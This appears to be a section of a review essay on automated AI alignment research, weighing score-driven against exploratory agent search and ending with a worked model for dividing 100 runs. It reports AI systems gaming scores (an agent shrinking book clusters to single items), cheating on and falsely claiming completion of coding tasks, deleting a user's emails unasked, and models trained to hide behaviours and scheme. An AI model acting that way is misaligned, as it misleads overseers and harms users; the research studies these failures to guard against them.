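Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested ways of finding unknown failures in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An investigator agent then tried to find the behaviour. Its most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts, which suggests that breadth helps in this kind of search. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour, and nobody knows which of their methods, if any, resembles the way a failure arises by accident.

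### The case for room to explore

Agents that work only on problems with a score will do little about failures that nobody has measured yet. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. Each measurement would take a long time, so agents could test few ideas. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

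Useful steps may also not change any current score. A tool for reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity might eventually help with honesty, sycophancy and hidden goals, but building it would not immediately lower a sycophancy score. An agent that keeps only changes that improve a score would discard the tool, much as the program searches discarded new kernels that were slow at first.

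Agents also tend to accept whatever score they are given. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe twelve weeks in which language-model agents worked on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. One part sorts books into groups, those groups into smaller ones, and so on. Its main score was

coherence = 0.5·*L*₁ + 0.3·*L*₂ + 0.2·*L*₃

where each *L* is the average similarity of books in the same group at that level. The agent discovered that it could raise the score by making the groups smaller. The deepest groups shrank until many held a single book, which made them useless for browsing.

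The researchers added a constraint and further scores for genre and group size. In 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, the agent never met the targets for coherence, genre and group size together, and it never questioned whether that was possible. The researchers call this behaviour metric fixation. They concluded that the targets conflicted and designed a separate processing step to handle this outside the model.

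Part of this was by design, since the agent could not change the evaluation. That is a sensible rule because an agent that can rewrite its own score can cheat. But such an agent could still report a problem with the score, and this one did not.

The other part of the project provides a counterexample. The agent's score was how often a book's six nearest neighbours included the customer's actual next purchase. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed that about 83% of the books were missing from the system because no purchase linked them to another book. It built a fallback that used the books' text, which expanded coverage 5.8-fold in one iteration. Nobody had set coverage as a goal, and since coverage trades off against the official score, an agent that kept only changes that raised the score might have discarded the fallback. The agent could see the gap only because its instructions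 included statistics about the data. Room to explore therefore depends on what an agent can see and change, as well as on its goal.

### The case for fixed goals

The main reason for caution about unscored work comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the alignment research for the next. They assume that no agent is deliberately sabotaging the work. Their argument has six steps:

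1. Before people deploy a new agent, they need an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the agent is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Nobody can safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply. This is a fuzzy task, one without clear criteria for success.
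3. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Agents trained on that judgement will make errors that human reviewers then fail to notice.
4. These errors are likely to be harder to spot than those in human research.
5. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, people might discover the error only after deploying a misaligned model.
6. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and nobody yet has a reliable way to train them to.

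A safety assessment can be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent is scheming before any research, and ten studies each double the odds that it is not. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on one assumption about how models work, with a 10% chance that the assumption is false and the studies are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

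Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the fourth step. Training for human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. They produce more research than people can read carefully, and in future their arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow.

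The evidence for this step is still thin. Bowkis and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5, which falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. But researchers caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The human reviewers of the two AI-written papers in the previous section also had little trouble finding the faults. This evidence doesn't refute the argument either, because it can't include errors that nobody has detected.

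The sixth step conflicts with the hope behind the weak-to-strong research. Wen and colleagues want to solve a graded problem and apply the solution to ungraded ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that checking whether the solution transfers requires evaluating performance on the ungraded problem, which people can't do reliably. One alternative is to split a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can combine the easier judgements when their uncertainties are correlated.

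Bowkis and colleagues propose testing such methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. The experts' verdicts would show whether a method improves the non-experts' judgement.

Their argument supports a trustworthy acceptance test more than a fixed score for agents to maximise. A score is a proxy, and somebody still has to judge how much it matters. If agents write their own metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect every later study that optimises for that metric. Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research, including judging whether it is broad enough, among the tasks that people supervise badly. So people may misjudge how much their agents should explore.

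### Creativity and control

Another objection to open-ended search is that its designers have less control over what it produces. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what the designers want, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. The reward in an ordinary search directly translates what the designers want, while the reward in an open-ended search reflects their guess about which conditions will eventually produce it. Evolution, for example, rewarded only survival and reproduction. It produced human intelligence, but humans can also act against what evolution rewarded, as they do when they use contraception.

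Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, an agency controls what scientists work on and what they may share, which probably slows progress a great deal. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know the best arrangement.

One problem they pose is how to find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one, for instance how to collect novel robot behaviours without a single crash. Such a rule could hinder the search. Lehman and Stanley expected novelty search in a maze to begin with different ways of hitting a wall, so a ban on crashes might have removed its first stepping stones.

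The evidence on steering such systems is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve.

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) build on the definition by Hughes and colleagues, under which an open-ended system always goes on to produce things that are harder to predict. They conclude that a safety check made today may not hold for what the system produces later. They also argue that nobody can maximise safety, speed and novelty at once.

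However, unpredictable results are not necessarily dangerous. For example, a theorem may be harmless even if nobody could predict that a system would prove it. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment does not follow from the definition alone. One of their examples is an agent that deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. The agent was carrying out an ordinary task, so the example is weak evidence about open-ended search in particular.

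They also answer three replies to their position:

- Some researchers expect groups of open-ended agents to develop cooperative behaviour without outside control. Sheth and colleagues answer that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a longer or less restricted one.
- Open-ended search can make models safer by generating varied attacks to test them. Sheth and colleagues agree, but say that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to foresee.
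- Sceptics think that constraints will either fail or remove the benefits of open-endedness. Sheth and colleagues answer that they want early safety analysis, not broad limits on development.

Hughes and colleagues, who favour open-ended systems, think safety and open-endedness should be pursued together. They treat solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for any system worth building. A fixed goal does not guarantee safety either. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that a powerful optimiser given a slightly wrong objective could take extreme measures to achieve it.

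Agents that test training methods on small models in a sandbox can do only limited harm by exploring. The greater danger is probably that people accept a flawed method and use it on a powerful model, the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe.

### Designs in between

Several designs leave the search fairly open but keep a fixed test. The weak-to-strong study did this by using vague starting directions, which prevented entropy collapse. Chen and colleagues, however, found no gain from complete human ideas on the seven alignment failures where they tried them.

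Another option is a minimal criterion, such as Chen and colleagues' limit on how many harmless requests a model may refuse. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much more complex or novel each result may be than the last, so that reviewers can keep up. Such a limit would help with the volume of research that worries Bowkis and colleagues, but it could exclude a large and valuable advance.

A team can also let agents follow the score and redirect them only when they stall. In the Amazon project, a second agent stepped in when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five iterations. It suggested a different part of the design space and then withdrew. A three-iteration window triggered it on noise, and an eight-iteration window wasted computing time. Its most useful suggestion was that the problem lay in the input data, not the model. The share of purchases that the system anticipated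 then rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three iterations. It later reached 6.90% on the best test date and averaged 6.18% over 11 dates, compared with 3.79% for the engineers' hand-tuned version. Chandran and colleagues had no controlled comparison, so some of the gain may have come from running more iterations.

However agents search, people need a test that the agents cannot influence. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) recommends trusting a claim only after it survives tests on evidence outside the agent's control. It also warns against telling agents exactly how a reviewer caught them, because they adapt to repeated feedback. Wen and colleagues advise testing methods on new data sets.

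People could also redirect the agents from time to time. Du and Chung think light guidance could help with agents' weak research judgement, but systems that rely more on guidance are harder to scale up.

### Dividing 100 runs

A lab could also reserve some of its runs for exploration. Suppose it can afford 100 independent runs and needs only one success. A goal-directed run follows the score and succeeds 2% of the time if the score is sound, but never if it is deceptive. An exploratory run ignores the score and succeeds 0.5% of the time either way. These figures are assumptions for illustration. If *d* is the chance that the score is deceptive, *g* goal-directed runs and *e* exploratory runs give

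P(at least one success) = (1 − *d*)·(1 − 0.98^*g* · 0.995^*e*) + *d*·(1 − 0.995^*e*)

| Chance that the score is deceptive | All goal-directed | Even split | All exploratory | Best number of exploratory runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 62% | 39% | 0 |
| 35% | 56% | 54% | 39% | 14 |
| 50% | 43% | 47% | 39% | 45 |
| 65% | 30% | 39% | 39% | 76 |
| 80% | 17% | 32% | 39% | 100 |

When the chance of deception is 50%, splitting runs evenly between goal-directed and exploratory search does better than committing them all to either one. Some mix is best whenever that chance is between about 29% and 75%. Every run should be goal-directed below that range and exploratory above it.

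If the score is as likely to be deceptive as not, the best plan has 55 goal-directed runs, because each failure makes it more likely that the score is deceptive. After 55 failures, that probability has risen from 50% to about 75%. Another goal-directed run then has a 25% × 2% = 0.5% chance of success, the same as an exploratory run. A lab could therefore start with goal-directed runs and switch to exploration after about 55 failures. With a budget of only 20 runs, it should not explore at all, since 20 goal-directed runs give a 17% chance of success and an even split gives 14%.

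The result also depends on the success rates. With 100 runs and even odds that the score is deceptive, exploration should get no runs if its success rate is below about 0.24%, and all of them if it is above about 1%. The result also depends on the assumption that a deceptive score always prevents goal-directed runs from succeeding. If they still succeeded 0.2% of the time, making all 100 runs goal-directed would give a 52% chance of success, slightly better than the 51% from an even split.

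Assuming that the runs are independent is generous, because agents often converge on the same ideas. If the 50 exploratory runs were equivalent to only ten independent attempts, the even split's chance of success would fall from 47% to 35%. Goal-directed runs can overlap too. If 100 of them were equivalent to only 50 independent attempts, their chance of success would fall from 43% to 32%.

The calculation also assumes that the lab can recognise a success. Suppose its acceptance test wrongly passes 1% of failed runs. At even odds, an even split would produce an average of 0.75 real successes and about one false success, so more than half of the results that passed would be wrong. Extra runs of either kind would add false successes along with real ones. For a problem like eliciting latent knowledge, where no trustworthy test exists, a better test would therefore help more than a better division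 of the runs.
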